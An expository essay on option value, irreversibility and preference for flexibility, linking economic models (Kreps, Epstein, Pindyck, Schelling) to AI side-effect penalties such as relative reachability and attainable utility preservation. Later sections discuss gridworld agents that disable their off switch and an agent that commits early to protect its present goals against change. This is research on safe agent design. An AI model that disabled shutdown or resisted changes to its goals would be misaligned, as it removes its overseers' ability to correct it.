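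Fisher argues that this value, the value of information, is formally equivalent to the quasi-option value. Both depend on learning and on being free to postpone, but they are not always equal. A firm that waited a year and then built without seeing the price would make about 27.3 in today's money, so the quasi-option value is 11.4, while the value of information is 8.6. Fisher subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the remaining terms, which is valid only if waiting would be the better choice even without learning. When learning changes the decision, the firm's gain from postponing is the value of information.

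### How much the agent must learn, and how soon

michaelcohen suggests replacing uncertainty about the utility function with expected information gain. To measure it, he uses the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's beliefs now and its beliefs m steps later,

E[KL(beliefs at time t + m ‖ beliefs at time t)],

which is roughly how badly the agent expects its present beliefs to match its later ones. It is zero if the agent expects its beliefs to stay the same. An agent that gives two goals equal probability and will learn for certain which is correct expects to gain one bit.

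A positive information gain is necessary for a quasi-option value but not sufficient. If the preserved valley were equally likely to be worth 40 or 0, and development were worth 50 in both cases, learning the valley's value would still give the owner one bit of information. That information would be worth nothing because the owner would develop either way.

The same gap appears when information is partial. Suppose the owner of the original valley commissions a survey for the species that is right with probability q, whether or not the species is there. If the survey finds the species, preservation is worth 90q on average, which exceeds 50 only if q is above 5/9. A survey that is right 55 per cent of the time therefore changes the owner's beliefs but not the decision. When q is above 5/9, preserving now is worth 45q + 25, which exceeds the 60 from developing now only if q is above 7/9, or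 about 78 per cent. A survey that is right 70 per cent of the time would be useful to an owner who had already waited, but it is not worth waiting for.

These figures assume that the owner interprets the survey correctly. One of Shah's main doubts about utility uncertainty is that the designer has to choose how strongly an observation supports one utility function over another, and no fact about the world guarantees that the choice is right. If the owner trusts the survey completely but its results are pure chance, the owner preserves the valley half the time, for an average value of 45, and develops it late the other half. Waiting then yields an average of 47.5, less than the 60 from developing at once, although the owner calculated 70.

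Information may also arrive late. Let the agent in the button example learn a and b in each period with probability p, and let it keep holding as long as it likes, with each period multiplying the value by d. Holding for one more period is worthwhile if

d(1/2 + p/6) ≥ 1/2.

At d = 0.9, p must be at least 1/3 for waiting to be worthwhile. If p always stays above that, the agent waits until it learns. If p starts at 1/2 and halves every period, the agent waits only once. If it has learned nothing by then, it presses because p has fallen to 1/4, even though it is as unsure as it was at the start.

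We should expect an agent's rate of learning to fall. michaelcohen cites a theorem that an agent's expected information gain under its own policy goes to zero, and calls this "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem describes only the limit and gives no rate. michaelcohen replied that he believed the gains have a finite sum, so they must shrink faster than 1/t. A finite sum doesn't quite imply this, because a larger gain could recur at longer and longer intervals, but it does limit how often the agent can expect to learn much. For example, an agent with ten equally likely goals has about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so there can be at most 332 steps at which its expected gain, judged from the start, is a hundredth of a bit or more.

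The agent may also stop learning before it knows its goal, perhaps because its policy no longer leads to informative situations. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. michaelcohen concludes that the agent would need a good grasp of the true utility function by then, and suggests this might mean being able to identify the optimal policy. Shah thinks that is too strict. A household robot can do well enough without finding the best cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly. For irreversible choices, the important questions are whether the step is good under some of the remaining goals and bad under others, and how bad a mistake would be.

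### Preference for flexibility

So far, we have taken the possible utility functions as given. We can also start from an agent's choices and ask whether it acts as if it were unsure of its future tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, does this for choices between menus, where a menu is a set of items from which the agent will later pick one. For example, a diner choosing a restaurant months ahead is choosing between menus.

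If the diner knows that she will want fish, a menu of fish and steak is worth the same to her as fish alone. In general, someone who knows her future taste values a menu at the value of its best item, so a two-item menu is never worth more to her than the better item alone. If she values the pair more than either item alone, that is a sign that she expects to learn something about her taste before dinner.

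For a finite set of items, Kreps needs only weak conditions:

- The agent can rank all menus consistently.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. This is the preference for flexibility, also called monotonicity.
- If adding the items in y to menu x makes no difference, it still makes no difference after the items in another menu, z, have joined x.

The last condition is reasonable because the agent will eventually choose only one item. If adding steak to a menu with fish doesn't make the menu better, adding steak to a menu with both fish and pasta won't make it better either.

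Kreps proves that any ranking with these properties has the form

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where the sum runs over possible tastes s and the maximum over items b in the menu x. Under each taste, the agent picks its best item from the menu, and the menu's value is the total over all tastes. An agent that will learn nothing would instead have to pick one item for every taste at once, which gives the maximum of the sum, max Σ U(b, s). Moving the maximum inside the sum is what gives the larger menu its extra value, and it is also the difference between the two terms of the quasi-option value.

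The theorem assumes a preference for flexibility, so it does not prove that agents ought to have one. It shows that a ranking with these properties could come from an agent that expects to learn its taste before choosing. The possible tastes are part of the mathematical description rather than an assumption of the theorem, and the agent need not be able to list them.

### POWER as the value of a menu

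Turner and colleagues measure a state's options with POWER, which has the same form. The menu is the set of visit distributions available from a state, and each reward function is a taste. Once we leave out the current step and rescale, the shares in each visit distribution add up to 1, so it is in effect a lottery over states. POWER is the average, over reward functions, of the best expected reward available from this set.

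The average in POWER describes an observer's ignorance about agents that know their goals, but the same number has a meaning for an uncertain agent. If the agent moves to state s and learns its reward function on arrival, its expected total from then on is

E[R(s)] + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s, γ).

Such an agent should therefore move to the state with the most POWER when all states have the same expected reward. In the five-state graph with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, going to Junction is worth 6.5 from arrival onwards, compared with 5 for End. An agent that will never learn its reward function expects 5 from either state, so it has no reason to prefer Junction.

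This makes POWER a better guide for an agent that will soon learn its goal than for one that already knows it. In the detour example, two thirds of random agents went northeast and gave up one lasting outcome because they knew they didn't want it. A patient agent that will learn its rewards after the first move should go north, since it can't yet rule out that outcome.

### Which tastes, and how likely?

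Kreps's theorem leaves the set of tastes surprisingly undetermined. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives the example of an agent that prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With three dishes, two quite different sets of tastes explain this preference.

| Dish | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 | Taste 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
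| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pasta | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under tastes 1 to 3, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. Under tastes 4 to 6, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. The ranking is the same even though the two sets of tastes don't overlap, so nobody could work out from the agent's choice of menus which tastes it is unsure about.

Dekel and colleagues solve the problem by letting menus contain lotteries and requiring each future taste to rank lotteries by expected utility. For example, a menu might contain fish and a coin toss between steak and pasta. Adding a coin toss between fish and steak leaves the menu's value at 5 under tastes 1 to 3, because the new item is not the best option under any of them. Under tastes 4 to 6, the value rises from 4.5 to 5, because the agent would pick the new item if it turned out to have taste 5.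 How much the agent values the added coin toss therefore rules out at least one of the two explanations.

With this richer set of menus, the set of possible tastes is essentially unique. Apart from a consistent and continuous ranking, this mainly requires that the agent be indifferent to being allowed to pick at random from a menu. Dekel and colleagues then show that if one agent values an addition to a menu whenever another does, the first agent's set of tastes that favour flexibility must contain the second's.

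They also drop the assumption that a larger menu is never worse. A dieter may prefer a menu of only salad to one of salad and cake because she expects to give in to the cake. In the additive version of their result, a taste like the one for cake enters the sum with a negative weight. The agent will still choose its favourite item under that taste, but in advance it prefers a smaller menu. Because the set of tastes is unique, one can identify which tastes make the agent want flexibility and which make it want to limit its later choices.

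In a correction to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) show that the general additive form requires a stronger continuity condition than the paper stated. In the case closest to Kreps, where larger menus are never worse and the agent satisfies a version of the independence axiom for menus, the original conditions are still enough to represent the agent's preferences as a sum over tastes with positive weights.

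Even then, menu choices don't reveal the probabilities. If we double all the utilities under one taste and halve its probability, the value of every menu stays the same. So we can't tell from menu choices whether an agent keeps an option open because it will probably want it, or because it would want it very badly in an unlikely case. If the agent also cares about something whose value doesn't depend on its taste, such as money, Dekel and colleagues suggest using that as a fixed unit for comparing stakes. Ahn and Sarver (2013) instead combine menu choices with data on how often the agent later chooses each item. If the agent has anticipated its own choices correctly, together these determine how likely each taste is and how much is at stake under it.

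## When is an irreversible commitment the better choice?

In the button example, an agent that would learn its utility function in time did better by holding than by pressing. That result assumes that the outcomes stay available during the wait, that the agent chooses well when the time comes, and that nobody else takes advantage of the delay. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may do better to commit early, even though it is still unsure what it wants.

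### When waiting puts the options at risk

The factor d, which has so far represented the loss from delay, can also represent the probability that A and B both survive the wait, with the agent getting nothing if they don't. An agent that will learn its utility function should hold only if d is at least 3/4, so it should press if the risk of losing both outcomes is above 1/4.

The risk of waiting justifies committing early only if it threatens both outcomes. If waiting has no other downside and can destroy at most one outcome, the agent should wait, because the surviving outcome is worth 1/2 on average, the same as the agent expects from pressing now.

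Waiting can itself be irreversible. A surgeon who postpones an operation until test results arrive keeps both treatments open only if the patient survives until then.

Both emitting carbon dioxide and cutting emissions can be hard to reverse. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how much damage they will do. But a power company that installs expensive equipment can't recover the money if the damage turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait. Kolstad (1996) analyses this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. In an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning lowers early emissions if the policy has no unrecoverable costs, but can raise or lower them if it does.

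Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, puts numbers on a case of this kind. Each ton of a pollutant in the environment does θ dollars of damage a year, and θ drifts up and down at random with volatility σ. A fraction δ of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. Society can end emissions permanently at any time, at an unrecoverable cost of k dollars for each ton of yearly emissions. If θ has no upward or downward trend and the interest rate is r, society should act once θ reaches

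θ* = m × k × r × (r + δ),

where m = h/(h − 1) and h = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2r/σ²). Without uncertainty, m is 1 and the formula is an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

In Pindyck's example, yearly emissions are 300,000 tons, ending them costs $2 billion, r is 4 per cent, δ is 2 per cent and σ is 20 per cent. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should act once the damage reaches $16 per ton. Uncertainty makes m equal to 2, so society should wait until the damage reaches $32. If the damage is now $20, acting immediately would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion.

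The permanence of the pollution enters the model through δ. If the pollutant never disappeared, the threshold would fall from $32 to about $21, so permanent damage justifies acting earlier. But permanence doesn't change m, and in this model greater uncertainty always means a longer delay. According to Pindyck, this is because adopting the policy commits society to its whole future cost, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He concedes that treating the entire cost as unrecoverable may be extreme.

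Other models give different results. Saphores and Carr find no simple effect of irreversibility when uncertainty about the environment is small, but conclude that society should cut emissions at once when that uncertainty is large enough. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that the unrecoverable cost of policy often has the larger effect, and re-examines this finding for cases where pollution can cross an avoidable tipping point. Neither cutting emissions now nor waiting is reversible, so society can't choose by preferring the reversible action and has to compare how much it could lose through each.

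### When better information favours the less flexible choice

The owner of the valley had to develop all of it or none, so the prospect of better information could only strengthen the case for waiting. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition that covers decisions about how much to commit.

An agent chooses x now and y later, and C(x) is the set of later choices that x leaves open. Between the two decisions it observes something about an unknown quantity Z, after which its beliefs about Z are π. The best it can then expect is

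J(x, π) = max over y in C(x) of E[U(x, y, Z)],

where the average uses the beliefs π. The agent chooses x to maximise the average of J over all the beliefs it might come to hold. Better information spreads those possible beliefs further apart without changing their average. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function, whose graph curves upwards, raises its average value, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers it. Epstein's condition is therefore:

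- If ∂J/∂x is convex in π, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x is concave in π, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged.

The derivative ∂J/∂x is the future value of slightly more x. If this derivative is neither convex nor concave in π, the effect depends on the particular information.

One of Epstein's examples is a planner who divides land between farms and highways. The planner can pave more farmland later but can't turn a highway back into a farm. Let x be the amount of farmland left after the first period. An extra acre has no additional future value if the planner will later want to pave it anyway. Otherwise, its value is the expected benefit of having one more acre of farm instead of highway. So

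∂J/∂x = max(0, expected benefit of one more acre of farm).

The expected benefit is linear in the planner's beliefs, and the larger of two linear functions is convex. Better information therefore leads the planner to keep at least as much farmland. The information matters only if some possible findings would lead the planner to pave more and others would not.

In Epstein's savings example, expecting to learn more later can lead a consumer to spend more now, even though she can't undo the spending. She divides her wealth over three periods, and before the second she learns something about the return on what she saves from then on. She can use that information better if she has more money left, but it also improves her prospects, so she can afford to spend more in the first period. Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its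 value to her as she gets richer.

Suppose she gives the three periods equal weight, and her first-period savings earn no interest. Each dollar she saves in the second period becomes either 4 dollars or 25 cents, with equal probability. The table shows how much of her wealth she saves in the first period.

| Relative risk aversion | She learns nothing in time | She learns the return before the second period |
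|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

With a relative risk aversion of 2, she saves less when she expects better information, so she has fewer options later. Her utility from spending c can be written as −1/c, and if she enters the second period with savings of x, knowing the return is worth about 0.42/x to her. The information is worth less when she has saved more, so expecting it gives her less reason to save. With a relative risk aversion of 1/2, the value of the information rises with her savings.

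*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* states the general point that better information favours flexibility if the value of information increases with flexibility. *The Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and the Irreversibility Effect* argues that information favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised. Its exception is an agent that is reluctant to shift consumption between periods (one with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution). In Epstein's example, this elasticity is 1 divided by relative risk aversion, so the exception matches the last row of the table.

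### Learning about a harmful product

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply Epstein's condition to the precautionary principle. Under that principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Gollier and colleagues ask whether a society that expects to learn more should take stronger measures now than one that expects to learn nothing.

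In their model, people consume amounts c₁ and c₂ of a possibly toxic good in two periods. A share ρ of the first amount is still harmful in the second period, and each harmful unit does an unknown amount of damage z. Second-period utility is

v(c₂ − z(ρc₁ + c₂)).

Early consumption therefore reduces later welfare directly, which paving farmland did only by limiting the planner's later choices.

Better information again has two effects. It lets society adjust its later consumption to the danger, so society can worry less about the future and consume more now. But it also makes later consumption depend more on what the research finds, and society may want to cut back early as protection against bad news. Gollier and colleagues show that better information reduces early consumption only if

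P ≥ 2A, where P = −v‴/v″ and A = −v″/v′.

A is absolute risk aversion, and P is prudence, which measures how strongly an agent saves in response to future risk. If relative risk aversion is constant, the condition requires it to be at most 1.

The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the damage can take only two values, or if v belongs to a family of functions in which 1/A is linear in consumption. For any v outside this family, better information increases early consumption in some environments and reduces it in others. Attitudes to risk alone therefore can't justify the precautionary principle for every kind of risk.

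These results don't require irreversibility. Gollier and colleagues add the constraint that society can't remove the toxic product faster than it decays, and compare the two cases numerically. The best information they consider raises the probability of high damage from 50 to 70 per cent, or lowers it to 30. With a relative risk aversion of 1/2, having this information rather than none cuts early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With a risk aversion of 1, information has no effect without the constraint, and reduces early consumption with it only if the information is good enough. At 2, better information raises early consumption without the constraint, but with it, better information reduces consumption over one range and raises it over another.

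Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, so in practice it is uncertain whether better information raises or lowers early consumption. Even where it raises early consumption, society should take the danger seriously. The result shows only that, of two societies with the same beliefs about the danger, the one expecting to learn should consume more of the product now.

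### A later self that chooses badly

An agent may also close an option because it doesn't trust itself with it, like the dieter who preferred a menu without cake. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model this kind of temptation. Someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning expects to crave a hamburger at noon. If u is her morning ranking and v measures how tempting each item is, menu M is worth

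U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y).

At lunch, she picks the item with the highest u + v. The last term is the v of the most tempting item on the menu. The value of the menu is the u of the item she picks, minus the amount by which the last term exceeds that item's v. This amount is her cost of self-control.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the vegetarian dish.

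| Menu | Mild craving (v = 3 for the hamburger) | Strong craving (v = 8 for the hamburger) |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 4 |
| Hamburger only | 4 | 4 |

With the strong craving she eats the hamburger, so having both items is no better than having the hamburger alone. With the mild craving she resists, but resisting lowers her utility by 3. In either case she should choose a vegetarian restaurant. In an older model by Strotz, the agent's preferences change between the two periods, so she gains from removing the hamburger only if she would otherwise have eaten it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she also gains if she would have resisted it, because she avoids the effort of resisting.

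Gul and Pesendorfer's key axiom, Set Betweenness, says that two menus combined are no better than the better menu and no worse than the worse one. In a reply accepted in 2008, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For example, a dieter may crave either cake or crisps, without knowing which. A menu of salad and cake tempts her half the time, and so does a menu of salad and crisps. A menu with all three always tempts her, so it is worse than either. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation can be random or can build up as a menu grows, and say they exclude such cases to stay close to the standard model.

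The same concern arises for an agent whose goals may change. Gallow argued that most agents with random goals would keep their current goals if they could. If an agent can't prevent the change, it can still make the important choice before the change happens. In the button example with d = 0.9, suppose there is a probability p that the agent's later goals are unrelated to its present ones. It would then choose between A and B at random, as far as its present goals are concerned, so holding is worth

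0.9 × [(1 − p) × 2/3 + p × 1/2].

This is more than the 1/2 from pressing if p is below 2/3. If the later goals were instead the exact opposite of the present ones, the agent would pick the worse outcome, which averages 1/3. In that case, it should press once p exceeds 1/3.

This calculation requires the agent to tell a change in its goals from a discovery about them. A person who comes to enjoy opera may have learned something about her tastes, while a person who becomes addicted to gambling probably hasn't, even though both now want something they didn't want before. An agent that treats every new desire as corruption will commit early and lose the benefit of learning, but one that treats every new desire as a discovery will never protect itself against a bad change.

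### When others respond to the agent's options

In the cases so far, nothing outside the agent responds to which options it keeps, but a person bargaining with the agent does. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) studies tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000, and the seller knows that the buyer would pay more if necessary. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

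The table gives each side's gain, assuming that the house is worth $15,000 to the seller and that the seller would otherwise hold out for $19,000.

| Result | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Sale at $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without the bet, the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house, so the seller can insist on that price. The bet makes him unwilling to pay that much. The seller can see this and does better to accept $16,000. The bet improves none of the buyer's payoffs and makes one much worse, yet he ends up $3,000 better off. The forfeit must exceed $4,000 to rule out every price above $16,000, because without it the buyer would gain almost $4,000 by buying at just over $16,000.

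The bet works only if the seller knows about it before deciding and nobody can cancel it. Schelling calls it "a needless surrender of flexibility" if the seller can't see and understand it. The seller might also pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer, so the buyer could bet with many people to make their release too expensive to buy. A buyer's agent with strict instructions can be just as committed without a bet if the directors who set the price limit can't meet again for months.

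Both sides can also commit at once. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter. Each offer becomes binding when it is signed, but the other person doesn't learn of it until it arrives. If both sign incompatible offers, there is no sale. A person who is known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no letter can stop him from committing.

*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains property rights with a game that lets us calculate this risk. Two players each decide whether to claim an asset worth V or defer to the other. If both claim, each loses c in the fight. The payoffs below, with player 1's first, use Myerson's values of V = 99 and c = 1.

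| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 defers |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 claims | −1, −1 | 99, 0 |
| Player 1 defers | 0, 99 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 visibly commits to claiming, player 2 does best to defer, and player 1 gets V = 99. Suppose, though, that with probability q player 2 has already made a commitment that player 1 hasn't yet seen, and that player 2 otherwise defers. If a fight costs each side c = 1, committing is worth V(1 − q) − cq to player 1, which is positive when q is below V/(V + c), or 99 per cent. If a fight cost each side 9,900, player 1 should commit only if q were below about 1 per cent. So when a fight would be disastrous, even a small chance that the other side has already committed is a strong reason to stay flexible.

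### A general preference for reversible actions

A rule that favours reversible actions is best supported when an agent can only act fully or not at all, expects to learn something relevant, and loses little by waiting. Deleting the only copy of a file to free some disk space is usually such a case. The file will still be there tomorrow, and by then its owner may have said whether she needs it. The rule doesn't help an agent choose when waiting is just as irreversible as acting, and it can mislead an agent that is bargaining or doubts its later judgement.

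Several reasons for committing can also justify it together when none would alone. In the button example with d = 0.9, holding was worth 0.6 to the learner and pressing 0.5. An additional one-in-ten risk of losing both outcomes would lower the value of holding to 0.54. A one-in-three chance that the agent's later goals are unrelated to its present ones would lower it to 0.55. Together they would lower it to 0.495, and the agent should press.

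## Can an agent be penalised for closing off options?

A designer who wants an agent to favour reversible actions can lower its reward whenever it makes something impossible. Designers usually do this because they may have written the wrong reward function. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat writing a reward function as a game with many rounds. The designer supplies a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designer corrects whatever went wrong before the next round. Correcting the reward function is enough if a factory robot went to the wrong place, but not if it broke an expensive machine on the way, because the machine stays broken even under the right reward function.

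Optimising its reward doesn't make the agent cautious in this way. The agent takes its reward function as given, so it doesn't expect to learn anything about its goal, and only the designer gains by waiting for the correction. Even if most reward functions favour leaving a vase intact, the agent's may not. The coffee-fetching robot had a return of 8.1 if it knocked the vase over and 6.6 if it walked round it. A one-off penalty of 1.6 for breaking the vase on the first step would make it walk round, but the designer would have to think of the vase beforehand. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that don't need a list of things to protect.

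### When the task requires an irreversible step

The simplest general penalty depends on how easily the agent can return to where it started. Write reach(x, y) for the reachability of state y from state x, which runs from 0 (never) to 1 (already there). The penalty is then

1 − reach(current state, starting state).

This gives the agent a reason to avoid irreversible steps if it can finish its task without them. If the task requires even one, the penalty rises to its maximum of 1 at that step and stays there, so any further damage adds no penalty.

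Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty in a gridworld, a simulated room divided into squares, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step. Pushing the box down is quicker but wedges it permanently in a corner. Pushing it right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so the penalty is 1 in both cases and the agent pushes the box down. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable wouldn't help, because the agent then couldn't reach the goal at all.

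### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues' solution is to count how many states the agent has made harder to reach, instead of looking only at the starting state. Let s be the current state and s′ the baseline, meaning the state with which we compare it. Relative reachability is

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x and |S| is the number of states. Only losses count, because the maximum replaces any gain with zero. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

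In a simplified version of the box room, for example, the box can slide along a row of four squares, starts on the second, and can otherwise go only into a corner below its starting square. We ignore the agent's own position and the time it needs. At the start, the agent can get the box to all five places. If it pushes the box down, the box stays in the corner and four of the five places are lost, so d is 0.8. If it pushes the box right, the agent can still slide it to any square in the row but can no longer get above it to push it into the corner, so one place is lost and d is 0.2. If the agent loses two more points by taking the longer route and incurs the penalty once, it pushes the box right whenever β is above 2/0.6, or about 3.3.

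In the original room, agents with this penalty came close to the best possible score, while those with the starting-state penalty got the worst. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each environment, using a score that reflected the designer's real preferences but was hidden from the agent. The result therefore shows that a good value of β exists, but not that a designer who has overlooked a side effect could find it.

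Averaging over all states also means that each additional vase the agent breaks adds less to its penalty. If a room contains n vases and each is either intact or broken, there are 2ⁿ possible states. Every breakage halves the number the agent can still reach, so the penalty is β/2 for breaking one vase, 3β/4 for two and 7β/8 for three. The tenth vase adds only about β/1000, so an agent that has broken nine for a good reason has little reason to spare it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. They also note that the exact method requires the reachability between every pair of states, which isn't practical to compute outside small gridworlds.

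### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each function Rᵢ, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected total the agent could get under Rᵢ if it took action a now. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for action a is

P(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × P(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

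Dividing by the last sum makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. The parameter λ loosely reflects how wrong the designer thinks the task reward R might be. If each vase had its own auxiliary function that gave reward for as long as the vase was intact, every breakage would add the same amount to P.

This method is called attainable utility preservation. It penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, even though a designer would normally welcome a more capable agent. If the designer is about to shut the agent down, the agent can keep its ability to earn every auxiliary reward by disabling the off switch, which makes its attainable totals higher than if it did nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also stop the agent from making improvements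 that people want.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds. The agent can wedge a crate in a corner in one, bump into a person in another and disable its off switch in a third. In the fourth, it can put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt that will destroy it, and in the fifth, it can stop a pallet on its way to somebody. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each. Unless otherwise noted, the penalised agents plan ahead with a perfect model of the world and compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

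| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, without planning | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The same, penalising losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The same, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| The same, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
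| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The agent without planning fails at the off switch because it looks only one step ahead. For example, an auxiliary function might give 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so its attainable total is only 1 lower than if it disables the switch immediately. If it instead predicts what happens when it keeps doing nothing, it compares disabling the switch with being shut down, and the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount rate of γ = 0.996 used in the experiments.

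### Why random goals were enough

For the auxiliary reward functions in these experiments, Turner and colleagues generated 30 functions, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. None of the functions referred to crates or people. They then varied the number of functions and found that five were enough. They argue that if the best attainable values of different goals were unrelated, an agent would probably need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They take the result as support for their intuition that these values tend to rise and fall together.

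The simplified box room helps explain this. Suppose each auxiliary function gives the five box positions independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough that only the best position it can reach matters. The best of five rewards averages 5/6. Wedging the box in the corner lowers this average to 1/2, a loss of 1/3, while pushing it right lowers it to 4/5, a loss of only 1/30. A single random function ranks the two pushes wrongly if it gives the corner the highest reward, which happens with probability 1/5. With five functions, the total loss ranks the pushes wrongly about 2 per cent of the time. In effect, the agent is estimating a fall in POWER from a small sample of goals.

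Penalties based on random goals are much worse at protecting something that few goals depend on. If the agent can reach n outcomes and destroys access to one of them, the average loss is 1/(n(n + 1)). With 1,000 outcomes, that is about one millionth, however much the designer cares about the lost outcome. The method works best when a side effect interferes with many goals, as breaking a factory machine does.

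### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for being able to do an unknown next task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely. The extra reward in state s is

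β × D × Σ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)],

where F(i) is the probability of task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, because the calculation treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops at any given step. The starting-state test is the special case in which the only possible next task is to go back to the start.

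The 2020 experiments include a modified version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which boxes stand in the way of an agent collecting coins. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't finish without an irreversible step. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. The sushi column refers to a restaurant with a conveyor belt, where the unwanted behaviour is taking a dish off the belt before a customer can eat it.

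| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural-network estimate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural-network estimate, with a baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

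Once there are coins to collect, the agent rewarded for being able to return does no better than an ordinary one, and pushes the boxes against walls where it can't retrieve them. The future-task agents go round the boxes. Computing the future-task reward exactly takes too much memory with three coins, and an agent that uses a neural network instead still causes about one side effect per episode. For the agents that used the exact reward, Krakovna and colleagues picked the highest β that still let the agent collect the full reward for its task. A designer could choose β this way without knowing which side effects to look for, whereas the method they used in 2018 required that knowledge.

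Anticipatory planning, a later approach from robotics, considers how much effort future tasks will take as well as whether they are possible. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot moving coloured blocks has to get one out of the way. A short-sighted planner puts it in the blue region, and must then move it again because the next task needs that region. The anticipatory planner puts it in the white region straight away, which takes slightly more effort at first. Either placement can be undone, but the anticipatory planner avoids the one that would create more work later.

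### Preventing other people's irreversible changes

In the sushi restaurant, the future-task reward without a baseline makes the agent worse than one with no extra reward. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes the sushi away to keep those tasks possible. Using the starting state as the baseline also gives an agent a reason to prevent anybody from changing the world. In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility with this baseline led to the same behaviour, and in the table above the attainable utility agent with this baseline stopped the pallet.

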